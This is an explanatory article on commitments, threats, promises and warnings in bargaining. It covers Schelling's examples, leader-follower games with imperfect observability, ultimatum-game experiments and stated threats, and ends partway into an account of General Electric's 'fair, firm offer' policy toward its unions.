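# Commitments and Threats in Bargaining

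## What commitments, threats and promises are

In bargaining, a commitment is an act by which one party fixes its own future conduct, or makes departing from it damaging to itself, before the other party chooses. Threats, promises and final offers are all commitments in this sense, and they can decide who gets what. When a buyer values a house more than its seller does, both gain from a sale at any price between their two valuations, but within that range every extra dollar for one is a dollar less for the other. Each would take a poor price over no sale, and each knows that the other would too, so these facts alone don't settle the price. If one party makes it impossible or ruinous for itself to move from a price in that range, the other can only accept that price or forgo the sale.

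Much of the vocabulary of the subject comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) set aside the search for mutually profitable arrangements and studied the part of bargaining in which more for one side means less for the other. His central, paradoxical claim was that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." Wealth, strength and skill in debate don't always help in such a contest, and they can hurt. Schelling remarked that a man who knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot.

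### The house buyer

In Schelling's main example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. Announcing a limit of $16,000 achieves little, because the seller knows that he would pay more. Schelling advises making the claim true, because truths are easier to prove than falsehoods. The buyer could move his business out of the neighbourhood so that the house was worth only $16,000 to him, but then he would gain nothing from the low price. He does better to make an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000 for the house, forfeiting $5,000 if he does.

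Suppose the seller holds out for $17,000. The buyer would gain $3,000 by agreeing if he hadn't made the bet, but with the bet he would lose $2,000, so he will walk away, and the seller can see that he will. If she would rather have $16,000 than keep the house, she sells at $16,000. Before subtracting the forfeit, the buyer would gain almost $4,000 at a price just above his limit, so the forfeit has to be at least that large. Had he bet only $3,000, he would still agree to $16,500 and come out $500 ahead, and a seller who had seen the bet would know it.

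A final offer is an unconditional commitment to one demand, which the other side can only accept or reject. Schelling imagined a society in which the words "cross my heart" bind absolutely, so the first person to attach them to a price wins. But if they bargain by letter, the buyer may commit to $16,000 while the seller's letter demanding $19,000 is already in the post, and there is no sale. The same danger exists wherever both sides can commit.

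### A leader and a follower

Game theory can show compactly what a commitment does. A game consists of players, the choices open to each, and payoffs, which are numbers for how much each player values each outcome. *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) works through a small game from Bagwell's *Commitment and observability in games* (1995), in which a leader and a follower each choose S or C. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

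| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The letters C and S refer to two models of rival firms deciding how much to produce. C is the output a firm chooses in Antoine Cournot's model, where the firms choose at the same time. S is the output a firm chooses in Heinrich von Stackelberg's 1934 model, where one firm chooses first. S is large for the leader and small for the follower, which produces less because of the leader's large output.

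Suppose both choose at once. The leader does better with C whatever the follower does. C gives the leader 6 rather than 5 if the follower plays S, and 4 rather than 3 if the follower plays C. The follower can work this out, and its best response to C is also C, which gives it 4 rather than 3. Both play C and end at (4, 4). This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own.

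Now the leader moves first, visibly and irreversibly. A follower who sees S gets 2 by playing S and 1 by playing C, so it plays S. A follower who sees C plays C. The leader therefore gets 5 from S and 4 from C, so it plays S. Economists call this gain the first-mover advantage, or Stackelberg advantage. The follower loses more than the leader gains, since the follower's payoff falls from 4 to 2 and the total falls from 8 to 7.

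Once the follower has settled on S, the leader would rather switch from S to C and get 6 instead of 5. The follower would also prefer this, since it would get 3 instead of 2. But a follower who expected the switch would have played C from the start, and they would be back at (4, 4), so the leader gets 5 only if it cannot switch.

The game in which the leader moves first has another Nash equilibrium. The follower plans to play C whatever it sees, so the leader, expecting 3 from S and 4 from C, plays C. Neither player gains by changing its plan alone, because the follower never has to respond to S. But a follower who did face S would lose a point by answering with C. Game theorists exclude such plans with a stricter requirement, subgame perfection. Each player's plan must be the best available from every point the game could reach, including points that the plan itself keeps the game from reaching.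 Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, analyse a nearly identical game and find that, of its two equilibria without randomising, only the one in which the leader plays S is subgame perfect.

A commitment is credible when the other side believes its maker will carry it out. If the players reason well and know each other's payoffs, subgame perfection is a good test of whether the other side should believe it.

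### Threats, promises and warnings

The follower's plan is an empty threat because nothing binds the follower to carry it out. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, defined a threat as the assertion that one will do something in a contingency the other party's behaviour controls, though one would plainly prefer not to do it if the contingency arose. The threat works only if the follower can bind itself. Suppose that, before the leader moves, the follower binds itself to answer S with C. The leader now gets 3 from S and 4 from C, so it plays C. The follower gets 4, twice what it would otherwise have got, and never has to carry out the damaging response.

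The leader's commitment to S fixes an action, while the follower's threat fixes a reaction to what the leader does. The threat is worthless once the leader has moved irrevocably, so Schelling thought the best defence against a threat is to carry out the act before the threat arrives. For example, police departments give their officers numbered traffic tickets that nobody can erase. If an officer writes down the licence number before speaking to the driver, it is too late for the driver to deter him with a threat.

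The follower could also gain by a promise. Suppose it binds itself to answer C with S. The leader now gets 6 from C and 5 from S, so it plays C, and the follower gets 3 instead of 2. Keeping the promise means giving up 1, since once the leader has played C, the follower would rather play C and take 4. In ordinary commercial life, the power to promise often rests on the corporation's legal right to be sued. A firm that nobody could sue would have trouble borrowing money.

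Schelling found the border between threats and promises hard to draw. He considered defining a promise as a commitment that the second party can enforce or release as it chooses, but admitted that some irreversible manoeuvres have the effect of a promise without fitting this definition. Many commitments combine a threat with a promise. For example, threatening spies with relentless pursuit will not make them come forward unless the pursuers also promise immunity to those who do. For most purposes, a promise can be defined more simply as a commitment to benefit the other side if it complies, made by someone who would prefer not to honour it when the time comes.

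Schelling proposed the word "warning" for a third case. A householder who tells a trespasser that she will call the police is warning him, because she will want to call them anyway. If she says that she will shoot him, she is threatening him. Someone who gives a warning is reporting their real incentives, so they need no commitment, though they may still need evidence to be believed. In the game above, "if you play C, I will play C" is a warning from the follower, who gets 4 by answering C with C and 3 otherwise. (The follower has no reason to give this warning, since a leader who heeds it plays S.) Refusing a poor offer can also resemble a threat, and telling the two apart requires separate tests.

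These commitments differ in when, if ever, their makers wish to be free of them:

| Commitment | Payoffs if it works | Cost of keeping it if it works | Cost of keeping it if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S regardless | 5, 2 | 1 (5, not 6) | 1 (3, not 4) |
| Follower threatens C against S | 4, 4 | none | 1 (1, not 2) |
| Follower promises S against C | 6, 3 | 1 (3, not 4) | none |
| Follower warns of C against C | 5, 2 | none | none |

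A threatener regrets a threat only if it fails, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. Promises are the reverse, since they have to be kept when they work. Slantchev (2014) says in *National Security Strategy* that threats are costly when they fail and promises when they succeed. Someone who only gives a warning has made no commitment to regret. The leader who has committed to S would regret it whether it succeeded, as with a promise, or failed, because C always gives one point more. The house buyer regrets his bet only if the seller turns out to want $17,000. If his offer works, he pays $16,000 and has no wish to pay more.

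A successful threat does not have to be carried out, so the threatener has reason to make it as certain as possible that it would carry out the threat if the threat failed, and little reason to limit the harm it threatens. Schelling held that a threat is too large only if its size makes it hard to believe. He also rejected a view then common in game theory, that a threat is plausible only if it would hurt the target more than the threatener. If the follower's payoff from answering S with C were −100 instead of 1, the leader would still compare 3 with 4 and play C, provided that the follower had really bound itself, though binding itself would be much harder. Schelling allowed that if either side might make a mistake, the threatener has to weigh its own losses, because it may have to suffer them.

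Weakness can also protect the target of a threat. If the leader's payoff at (C, C) is lowered from 4 to 2, the follower's threat leaves the leader a choice between 3 from S and 2 from C, so the leader plays S anyway. A follower who foresees this will not make the threat, so the leader gets 5 and is better off because its payoff at (C, C) is lower.

### What makes a commitment hold

A commitment has to be irreversible, and the other side has to observe and understand it. The house buyer's bet may be reversible, because the seller can offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer, adding that otherwise she will sell for $16,000 and the third party will win nothing. The third party is better off accepting. Schelling concluded that contracts of this kind mostly move the negotiation to another place and person. How strongly they bind depends on how hard that person is to reach or how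 well known they are for never renegotiating. Betting with many people would also help, since the seller would have to buy out all of them.

Failures of observation and understanding can be just as damaging. In 1950 the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan announced that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. It had not settled the base figures, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had raised or cut a country's aid, and the plan was not very convincing. Vague terms have a similar effect. Once the forbidden act has happened, neither side wants the punishment, so both will look for a reading of the threat that avoids it. A target who can see such a loophole in advance will discount the threat. Even a real and visible constraint sometimes fails to persuade. Slantchev gives the example of a leader used to totalitarian government who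 cannot believe that an American president is unable to overrule Congress. If Congress does bind the president, the two leaders may fail to reach an agreement where a president free of that constraint would have reached one.

The bet on the house is a penalty the buyer imposes on himself for backing down. In the game of S and C, a penalty slightly larger than 1 has the same effect, whether the leader attaches it to playing C or the follower attaches it to breaking its threat or promise. A penalty smaller than 1 changes nobody's choice and is simply a loss. Schelling drew an odd consequence from this. Suppose one player needs a penalty of more than 3 to make its threat convincing, the other needs more than 4, and the only available penalties are between 3 and 4. The second player then loses because it cannot impose a large enough penalty on itself.

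Delegation gives the decision to someone with different instructions or incentives. A buyer whose board has authorised $16,000 and will not meet again for months cannot agree to a higher price. An insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private motorist because it must also consider future accidents. A creditor who uses a collecting agency never has to hear the debtor's pleas.

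The insurer's case already involves reputation. A negotiator who can say "if I did it for you, I'd have to do it for everyone else" would weaken their position in future bargains by conceding in this one. The tactic works only if outsiders can see both the first demand and the final settlement, so a party with no outside audience of its own may press for secret talks. It also favours the party with more bargains ahead. A union that deals with many employers can pledge its reputation when bargaining with a single-plant firm, which has nothing comparable to pledge.

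Finally, a party can remove its own options. A driver who speeds up until he cannot stop leaves the other driver to prevent the crash, provided that the other driver notices in time. Slantchev gives a numerical example in which two states in a crisis each decide whether to escalate. If one escalates alone, it gets 1 and the other gets −1. If both escalate, each gets −5, and if neither does, each gets 0. In one equilibrium, each escalates with a probability of one in five and expects an average payoff of −0.2. But if one state can first destroy its own means of backing down while the other watches, the other must choose between −1 and −5, so it backs down and the first state gets 1.

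When one side removes its own options, the other may respond by doing the same. When Japanese railway strikers sat on the tracks in 1957, Schelling suggested that an engine driver should set the throttle to a crawl, climb down from the cab in full view, and reboard after the train had passed through the station. The strikers could respond by locking themselves to the rails and throwing away the key, but this would work only if the driver learned of it before he left the cab.

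### What a leader can secure

Being able to commit does not always help. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ, so a leader who has to fix one face and show it always loses. The leader can avoid this by committing to a mixed strategy, that is, to probabilities, if the coin itself stays hidden. Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, studied this kind of commitment in two-player games with finitely many actions, where the follower sees the leader's probabilities and gives a best reply. They proved that the leader does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the same game played simultaneously. The leader also does at least as well as in any correlated equilibrium, where a trusted outsider gives each player private advice that each does best to follow. When the follower has several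 equally good replies, the leader's equilibrium payoffs may form an interval, and the comparison is then with the whole interval. Without such ties, the leader has only one equilibrium payoff. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, extended the analysis to a wider class of games.

In the game of S and C, the leader can do better by committing to a random mix of the two moves than by committing to S outright. If the leader plays S with probability *p*, the follower expects 3 − *p* from playing S and 4 − 3*p* from playing C, so it plays S as long as *p* is at least one half. The leader then averages 6 − *p*, so its best choice is the smallest *p* that keeps the follower playing S. At one half, the leader gets 5.5, half a point more than by committing to S outright, and the follower gets 2.5. Such a commitment is hard to make in practice because the follower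 has to be able to verify the probability, and seeing a single S or C gives it almost no evidence of that.

### When the follower sees imperfectly

So far, the follower has seen the commitment perfectly. Bagwell concluded that even slight noise in the follower's signal of the leader's move eliminates the first-mover advantage. If the leader is certain to play S, the follower will dismiss any signal of C as an error and play S. The leader can then get 6 by playing C, so it will not stick to S. If the leader is certain to play C, the follower will play C whatever the signal, and the leader has no reason to change. The only equilibrium without randomising is therefore the (4, 4) of the simultaneous game, even if the signal is wrong only once in a million times.

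Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, objecting to leaving out mixed strategies. Bagwell had worked out the mixed equilibria of his example but gave them little weight. Suppose the signal is wrong with probability ε, and the leader plays S with probability 1 − ε and C with probability ε. A signal of C then has two equally likely explanations: the leader played S and the signal was wrong, or the leader played C and the signal was right. The follower gains a point by playing S in the first case and loses a point in the second, so it is willing to randomise. If it plays S after such a signal with probability (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε), and always plays S after a signal of S, the leader is indifferent too, and neither player has a reason to change. If the signal is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the leader plays S 99 per cent of the time and averages about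 4.99. Committing with near certainty is worth almost as much as before, because the small remaining doubt gives the follower a reason to take the signal into account.

Turocy computes that this equilibrium exists as long as the signal is right at least three times in four. At that limit, the leader's average payoff is still 4.5. In *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) found that with any number of players, and barring coincidences in the payoffs, at least one subgame-perfect outcome of the noiseless game is approximately an equilibrium outcome when the noise is small.

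However, the equilibrium at (4, 4) also survives, as does another mixed equilibrium close to it, so the theory needs a way to predict which one the players will reach. Van Damme and Hurkens proposed a selection theory that picks the one near S. Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, reached a conclusion closer to Bagwell's. They modelled populations of players who learn or imitate over time. In all but one of the processes they studied, the population could settle where nobody gains from moving first, and often it could settle nowhere else. The exception assumed unrealistically well-informed players.

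Huck and Müller tested this on 120 economics students in Berlin, who played a version of the game for five rounds against changing partners. Some groups had perfect signals, and others had signals that were wrong 1 or 10 per cent of the time. With 1 per cent noise, 13 of 20 leaders chose S in the first round and 19 of 20 in the last. With 10 per cent, the number rose from 7 to 14, so noise put leaders off at first, but they became less cautious with practice. Only 14 of 20 leaders with perfect signals chose S in the last round, fewer than with 1 per cent noise, and Huck and Müller suspected that they had become bored. A five-round experiment with students doesn't show what experienced negotiators would do. Still, Bagwell's result did badly as a prediction about people, even if it is correct about equilibria without randomising.

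A commitment can also go unseen because the follower must pay to observe it. *The Fragility of Commitment* reaches a conclusion like Bagwell's for many standard games in which this cost is small. If the follower is sure of what it would see, it has no reason to pay to look, and the leader, unobserved, then has no reason to keep to S. Commitment regains its value in that model if players are imperfectly rational. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, shows that in contests where the follower chooses how precise a signal to buy, a mixed equilibrium fully preserves the leader's advantage.

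A party may also be tempted to bluff when the other side cannot observe it well. If the seller of the house cannot check whether the bet exists, the buyer might as well invent it and stay free to pay more. Massey (2014), in *Essays on the use of commitment and tough negotiation tactics in bargaining*, modelled parties who choose between binding themselves and bluffing, and who adjust over time to what others do. In the model, real commitment was more likely to prevail when bluffs were more likely to be detected. A seller who gains a reliable way to expose bluffs may therefore regret it, because buyers will have learned to make real bets.

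## Refusing a low offer in the ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, a proposer makes a responder a single offer on how to divide a sum of money, say $10. If she accepts, both get the shares he proposed, and if she rejects the offer, both get nothing. The rules prevent the proposer from improving his offer, a commitment that Schelling's house buyer had to arrange with a bet. The responder has no comparable commitment, because whatever she resolved beforehand, once she is offered $2 she has to choose between $2 and nothing.

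If both players care only about money, the responder would accept any positive amount, so in a subgame perfect equilibrium the proposer offers the smallest one. *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) points out that every possible division is nevertheless the outcome of some Nash equilibrium. For example, if the responder plans to reject anything below $5 and the proposer offers $5, neither can gain by changing only their own plan. Subgame perfection rules out the responder's plan, just as it ruled out the follower's plan to answer S with C.

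### What people offer and reject

Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982), in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*, ran the first experiment, with sums of up to 10 German marks. Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, give the main figures. Seven of 21 proposers offered half, and the average offer was 37 per cent. In a second round a week later, with experienced players, only two proposers offered half and the average fell to 32 per cent. Experience had moved the proposers towards the standard prediction, but responders rejected five of the 21 offers in that round.

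Later experiments produced similar results. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen (2004) combined 75 results from 37 papers and found an average offer of 40 per cent and a rejection rate of 16 per cent. That rate is low because most proposers avoid the offers that people reject. According to *Social preferences across different populations*, a later meta-analysis, most responders reject offers of a fifth of the money or less. A proposer who follows backward induction and offers 5 per cent will usually get nothing. Güth and Kocher report that, given how responders behave, a proposer earns most by offering 40 or 50 per cent.

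Generous offers may come from a sense of fairness or from fear of rejection. The dictator game helps to separate the two because the recipient cannot refuse. Engel's meta-analysis of dictator games (2011) found that 64 per cent of dictators gave something and that the average gift was 28.3 per cent. The gap between that and the average ultimatum game offer of 40 per cent is only a rough measure of how much the responder gains from the power to refuse, since different people played the two games for different sums.

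What counts as a low offer also depends on how the players got their roles. When experimenters auctioned the roles, proposers paid about twice as much as responders and offered about a third of the money, and hardly anyone split it equally. Giving the proposer's role to players who scored better on a quiz also made equal splits less common.

Rejecting $2 costs a responder little. Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, ask how many people would turn down 1 per cent of ten million dollars. Earlier experiments had found little change in responders' behaviour as the stakes rose, including one in Slovakia that raised them 25-fold, to about 62.5 hours' wages. But low offers are rare in ordinary experiments, so there had been few chances to see whether people would reject them at high stakes. Andersen and colleagues designed their experiment to produce many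 low offers and used much larger sums. Responders rejected the same proportional offer less often as the stakes rose, with rejection rates approaching zero.

Oosterbeek and colleagues also found that with larger sums, responders rejected fewer offers and proposers offered somewhat smaller shares. The evidence on offers is less settled. Rotella, Larney and Barclay, in *Stake size effects in ultimatum game and dictator game offers*, note that earlier studies conflicted and that many had too little statistical power to detect an effect. The pattern in rejections is what one would expect if resentment works like the house buyer's forfeit. It can outweigh $2, but a responder who stands to lose enough will accept despite it.

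### Why anyone would refuse

In terms of money, a policy of rejecting $2 is a regretted commitment. The responder gains if proposers know of the policy and offer more, but loses $2 each time a proposer offers $2 anyway. A responder who is angry enough may not regret the rejection, but that leaves unexplained why people have a disposition that loses them money.

Rejections may be mistakes that responders have had little reason to correct. If a responder would have accepted $2 and the proposer offers $1, she loses $1 by rejecting it, while he loses the $8 he would have kept by offering $2. Learning or natural selection would therefore eliminate his mistake much faster than hers. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) studied several models of this kind in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*. All of them predict that the most common minimum acceptable offer should be zero, with higher minimums becoming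 steadily rarer, but laboratory data don't show this pattern.

Akdeniz and van Veelen conclude that a good explanation must include some way for responders to benefit from rejecting low offers. In their model, proposers can sometimes find out how little a responder will accept, so people who accept low offers get more of them. A disposition to reject low offers can therefore benefit a responder, even though each rejection is a loss. Responders can't get this benefit in an anonymous laboratory game, where the proposer knows nothing about them, so on this account they bring the disposition with them from outside the laboratory.

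### Is the refusal a threat?

A responder who says "I will reject anything below $5" sounds rather like she is making a threat. If she carries it out, the proposer loses $8, and the responder would rather not carry it out. Writers on bargaining have proposed several tests to distinguish threats from other regretted commitments, and four cases show how the tests differ.

The first case is extortion. A gangster tells a shopkeeper to pay $1,000 or he will burn down her shop. Burning it down would gain him nothing and might send him to prison. In the next two cases, two people bargain over $10 and could otherwise keep talking. In one, the proposer binds himself to a final offer of $2. In the other, the responder binds herself to reject $2. The last case is Parfit's hitchhiker, which decision theorists take from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man is stranded in the desert, and a selfish driver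 who is very good at reading faces will take him to town only if convinced that he will pay $100 on arrival. Once in town, he would rather keep the money. If he is the kind of person who would keep it, the driver will see this and leave him to die, so he needs to be able to commit himself to paying.

In the table, "yes" counts towards calling the commitment a threat.

| Commitment | Would its maker prefer not to carry it out? | Does carrying it out leave the target worse off than if they had never met? | Would the target gain by being known never to respond to it? | Is it pointless against a target sure not to yield? |
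|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Final offer of $2 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Rejecting $2 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Hitchhiker's promise | yes | no | no | yes |

Schelling's preference test, in the first column, identifies regretted commitments in general. Requiring that the act harm the target excludes the hitchhiker's promise, but it still includes the final offer and the rejection if losing a deal counts as harm. The test also depends on the committer's state of mind. If the gangster trains himself to enjoy arson, he no longer prefers to hold back, so his demand becomes a warning even though the shopkeeper is no better off.

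Comparing the outcome with what would have happened without any interaction gives the answers most people would probably give. A shopkeeper whose shop is burned is worse off than if he had never met the gangster, whereas a proposer whose offer is refused is back where he started. But choosing the baseline is difficult. Suppose a man finds a child drowning in a pond and demands $1,000 from her parents before he will pull her out. She would have drowned if he had never come by, so by this test he is offering a trade. Many people would call it extortion, because they think he ought to save her for nothing. When firefighters strike, the city and the union can each accuse the other of endangering the public because they use different baselines. Applying the test therefore requires a prior view of what people owe each other.

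The third column shows whether the target would gain from being known to ignore the commitment. A shopkeeper known never to pay gives gangsters no reason to threaten her, while a driver known never to trust promises loses $100 fares. This test separates extortion from trade without needing a baseline, but it classifies both commitments in the bargain over $10 as threats. A responder known to reject $2 will get better offers, and a responder who cares about money will accept $2 from a proposer known never to offer more. Each would gain by ignoring the other, so the test cannot settle which of them is making the threat. The answer also depends on how broad the reputation is, because a responder who refuses every final offer, including fair ones, gets nothing in the ultimatum game.

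The last test separates threats from acts that people have their own reasons for. A bank repossesses the house of a borrower who will never pay because it wants its money back. If a company has a cheaper supplier waiting, it is only giving a warning when it tells its current supplier to cut its price by 5 per cent or lose the contract. By this test, though, the hitchhiker's promise also looks like a threat, since there is no point in committing to pay a driver who will never stop. The test also fails to count a gangster's threat to burn the shop of someone he knows will never pay, because he may still commit to it to keep up his reputation and frighten her neighbours.

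Rejecting a low offer therefore differs from extortion only in that it leaves the proposer no worse off than before the two met. That seems a good enough reason to distinguish refusals from threats, at least when neither party had a claim to the money beforehand. But the distinction depends on which baseline one chooses, and someone who thought the proposer was entitled to his $8 could reasonably disagree.

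### Accepting a low offer some of the time

A responder who rejects everything below $5 gives a well-informed proposer good reason to offer $5. But if a proposer offers $4, perhaps by honest mistake, both get nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on decision theory, described a gentler rule in *planecrash*, a work of online fiction in which children learn to divide twelve sweets. A child offered five sweets instead of a fair six accepts with a probability slightly below 6/7. The child making the offer would keep seven if it were accepted, so on average he gets slightly less than the six he would have kept by offering a fair split.

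The same reasoning applies when the amount to divide is $10. If $5 is fair and the proposer offers a smaller amount *y*, he keeps 10 − *y* when the responder accepts. The unfair offer earns him less on average than the fair one if the probability of acceptance is below 5/(10 − *y*). The table shows this limit for each offer, along with the waste, which is the expected loss from rejections.

| Offer | Acceptance just under | Proposer expects just under | Responder expects about | Waste |
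|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 5/6 | $5 | $3.33 | $1.67 |
| $3 | 5/7 | $5 | $2.14 | $2.86 |
| $2 | 5/8 | $5 | $1.25 | $3.75 |
| $1 | 5/9 | $5 | $0.56 | $4.44 |

A responder who always rejects such offers would get nothing in every row. No rule can accept more often than the rates in the table without making some unfair offer worth as much to the proposer as a fair one. In the fiction, the children also widen the margin as the offer gets worse, so a proposer expects a little less from 8:4 than from 7:5.

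The rule is still a regretted commitment, because a responder who rolls a die over an offer of $4 and gets "reject" would prefer to take the $4. The proposer also has to know her probabilities, which are as hard to verify as the leader's mix of S and C. And he has to learn of the rule before he is bound to his offer, but a stubborn proposer may deliberately avoid learning of it in time.

Yudkowsky presents the rule as a way for people to cooperate when they honestly disagree about what is fair. In his story, two children divide the reward for solving a puzzle together, which is sometimes much harder for one of them. Both can apply the rule without treating a rejection as a punishment, and over time their ideas of fairness converge. Small disagreements waste little, but the responder bears almost all of the loss. If the proposer believes that $6 for himself is fair and offers $4, he expects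 just under $5, practically what he would have got by offering $5, while the responder's expectation falls from $5 to $3.33. The proposer therefore needs only a little pride to stick to his view. A wider margin would make him bear more of the loss but would lead to more rejections.

The rule also does not determine what is fair. Suppose the responder decides that $7 is her fair share and accepts lower offers just often enough to keep the proposer's expected gain from them below $3. A proposer who cares only about money will then do best to offer $7, so the rule works as well for an inflated claim as for a reasonable one. She could lower her claim whenever proposers often offer less, but then they would gain by offering less. In real negotiations, where there may be dozens of terms and many plausible ideas of a fair deal, two parties who never adjust their claims could waste nearly as much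 as if they rejected every unfair offer outright.

The rule extends to threats, but the probability then also depends on how much the threatener would lose by carrying out the threat. Suppose two drivers are heading for each other. If neither swerves, each gets −100. If one swerves, the driver who goes straight gets 5 and the other gets −1. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would be fair and worth 2 to each of them, but one driver instead commits to going straight. If the other swerves 97 per cent of the time, the committed driver expects 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, which is less than the coin toss would have given. The other driver expects about −4, which is much better than the −100 from never swerving.

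In general, if a threatener gains *G* when the target gives in, loses *L* when it carries out the threat, and would get *F* from a fair arrangement, the target should give in with a probability just below (*F* + *L*)/(*G* + *L*). A target that doesn't know these payoffs may give in too often and make the threat profitable. If the committed driver would really lose only 10 in a crash, he expects 4.55 against a target who swerves 97 per cent of the time, more than twice what the coin would give him. He therefore has a reason to exaggerate how much a crash would hurt him. Defenders of the rule advise giving in only as often as would keep the threat unprofitable on every plausible estimate of his payoffs, and never giving in to someone whose payoffs are entirely unknown. That removes the incentive to deceive, but the target then crashes far more often.

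### Threats put into words

In the standard ultimatum game, the responder can't say anything before the offer. Two experiments let people state threats, with rather different results on whether anyone carried them out.

In *Promises, Threats and Fairness*, Ellingsen and Johannesson (2004) studied the hold-up problem, where one party has to invest before the other agrees how to share the proceeds. A seller could spend 60 Swedish kronor to create 100. If she did, the buyer proposed a division of the 100. If she rejected it, neither got any of the 100, and she lost the 60 she had spent. Students in Stockholm played once, anonymously. If players are selfish, no seller should invest, because the buyer would offer next to nothing and she would accept it. In one version nobody could send messages, in another the seller could send a message with her investment, and in the third the buyer could send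 one before she decided whether to invest.

| | No messages | Seller writes | Buyer writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 40 | 33 | 30 |
| Sellers who invested | 35% | 64% | 53% |
| Average offer (kronor) | 48.57 | 63.33 | 70.00 |
| Investor's average profit (kronor) | −12.86 | −6.43 | 8.75 |

Nine of the 21 sellers who invested and could write to the buyer threatened to reject anything below a stated amount. Four of the buyers they threatened complied. The other five offered less, and only one of those five sellers rejected the offer. One buyer, told that the seller would refuse less than 80, offered 30, and the seller accepted. Buyers kept all ten of the explicit promises they made to sellers who then invested.

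Ellingsen and Johannesson explain this by supposing that people dislike both unequal outcomes and breaking their word. If a seller who has spent 60 kronor accepts an offer of 50, she is 10 down and the buyer is 50 up, a gap of 60. If she rejects it, she is 60 down and the buyer gains nothing, so she is 50 kronor worse off and the gap is still 60. If *a* measures how much she minds each krona by which she is behind, and *c* measures, in kronor, how much she minds going back on a threat, the largest offer she can credibly threaten to reject is (*c* + 100*a*)/(1 + 2*a*), as long as this is below the fair offer of 80. With *c* at 30, a selfish seller, whose *a* is zero, can raise her minimum from 0 to 30 by making a threat. If *a* is 1, the same threat raises it only from 33 to 43.

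For the buyer, disliking inequality has the opposite effect. Money that puts him unfairly ahead is worth less to him, so even a small reluctance to break his word makes him keep a fair promise. This depends on who is speaking. The stronger party made the promises and the weaker one made the threats, and Ellingsen and Johannesson suggest testing the reverse, with a promise from a hostage and a threat from a kidnapper. The sample is also very small, with only five challenged threats. Buyers might have been good at recognising empty threats, although Ellingsen and Johannesson doubt that people could do this from a short handwritten note.

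A threat can also change what its maker will want to do later. *Credible Threats*, a working paper by Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), models people who become angry when they get less than they expected and will then pay to hurt whoever caused it. In one game, the first player can share, which gives $7 to her and $13 to the second player, or grab. If she grabs, he can accept $3 and leave her with $17, or punish her so that both get nothing. If he expected her to grab, he isn't frustrated and takes the $3. If he expected her to share, he is $10 short, and his frustration lowers the value of accepting. His utility is his own payoff minus the product of her payoff, his frustration and θ, a measure of his temper. Accepting is therefore worth 3 − 170θ and punishing is worth zero, so he punishes if θ is above about 0.018.

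Both sets of expectations can be in equilibrium, and a threat can move the players from one to the other. If he threatens her and thinks she believes him, he comes to expect $13, and a grab will then make him angry enough to carry out the threat. Punishing her still costs him $3, but he now prefers to do it, so his threat has become a warning by Schelling's preference test.

Dufwenberg and colleagues tested this on 294 participants at Virginia Tech, who played 20 rounds with changing partners. In half the sessions, the second player could send a free-form message, and slightly more than half of the messages contained a threat. In the two-stage game just described and its variants, first players shared more often after a threat (65.84 per cent of the time) than after any other message (46.42 per cent). Second players punished grabbing more often if they had made a threat (43.07 per cent of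 the time) than if they had written something else (17.65 per cent), but they still did not carry out most of the threats that failed.

People chose whether to threaten, so some may have threatened because they already meant to punish. The link between threats and punishment remained when Dufwenberg and colleagues compared rounds played by the same person, but that comparison doesn't rule out a change of mood between rounds. Across all the games, the punishment rate after a grab was about 30 per cent with or without messages, which suggests that threats may partly have come from people who would have punished anyway. The players' stated plans are better evidence that messages changed something. In the two-stage games, second players put the chance that they would punish a grab at 38 per cent on average without messages and 45 per cent with them.

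The cost of carrying out a threat probably explains part of the difference from Stockholm. A seller there who rejected an even split gave up 50 of the 60 kronor she had spent. At Virginia Tech, punishing cost $1 to $5 and took $15 to $19 from the other player. In the two-stage games with messages, second players punished half the grabs when it cost them $1 and about a fifth when it cost $5.

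## General Electric's final offers to its unions

Unlike the proposer in the ultimatum game, a company that makes a final offer to a union can always raise it to avoid a strike. From the late 1940s, General Electric (GE), the largest American maker of electrical equipment, used publicity to commit itself to its offers. In *National Labor Relations Board, Petitioner, v. General Electric Company, Respondent*, the majority opinion of a federal appeals court, Kaufman (1969) traced the policy to a 1946 strike. GE gave in to the strikers, later called the settlement a "debacle", and adopted a new approach that Lemuel Boulware, a vice president, had urged. Others called it Boulwarism, a name the company considered hostile.

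GE's local managers first reported what their workers wanted. The company then researched the cost of various terms, settled on a package, and advertised it to employees and the public much as it advertised its refrigerators. It called the package a "fair, firm offer" and said it was holding nothing back. It would change the offer if a union pointed out facts it had overlooked, but not because a union disagreed or threatened to strike. GE despised ordinary haggling, in which both sides open with unreasonable demands and then settle in the middle, as they had expected all along. It thought haggling gave unions the credit for money the company had always been willing to pay.

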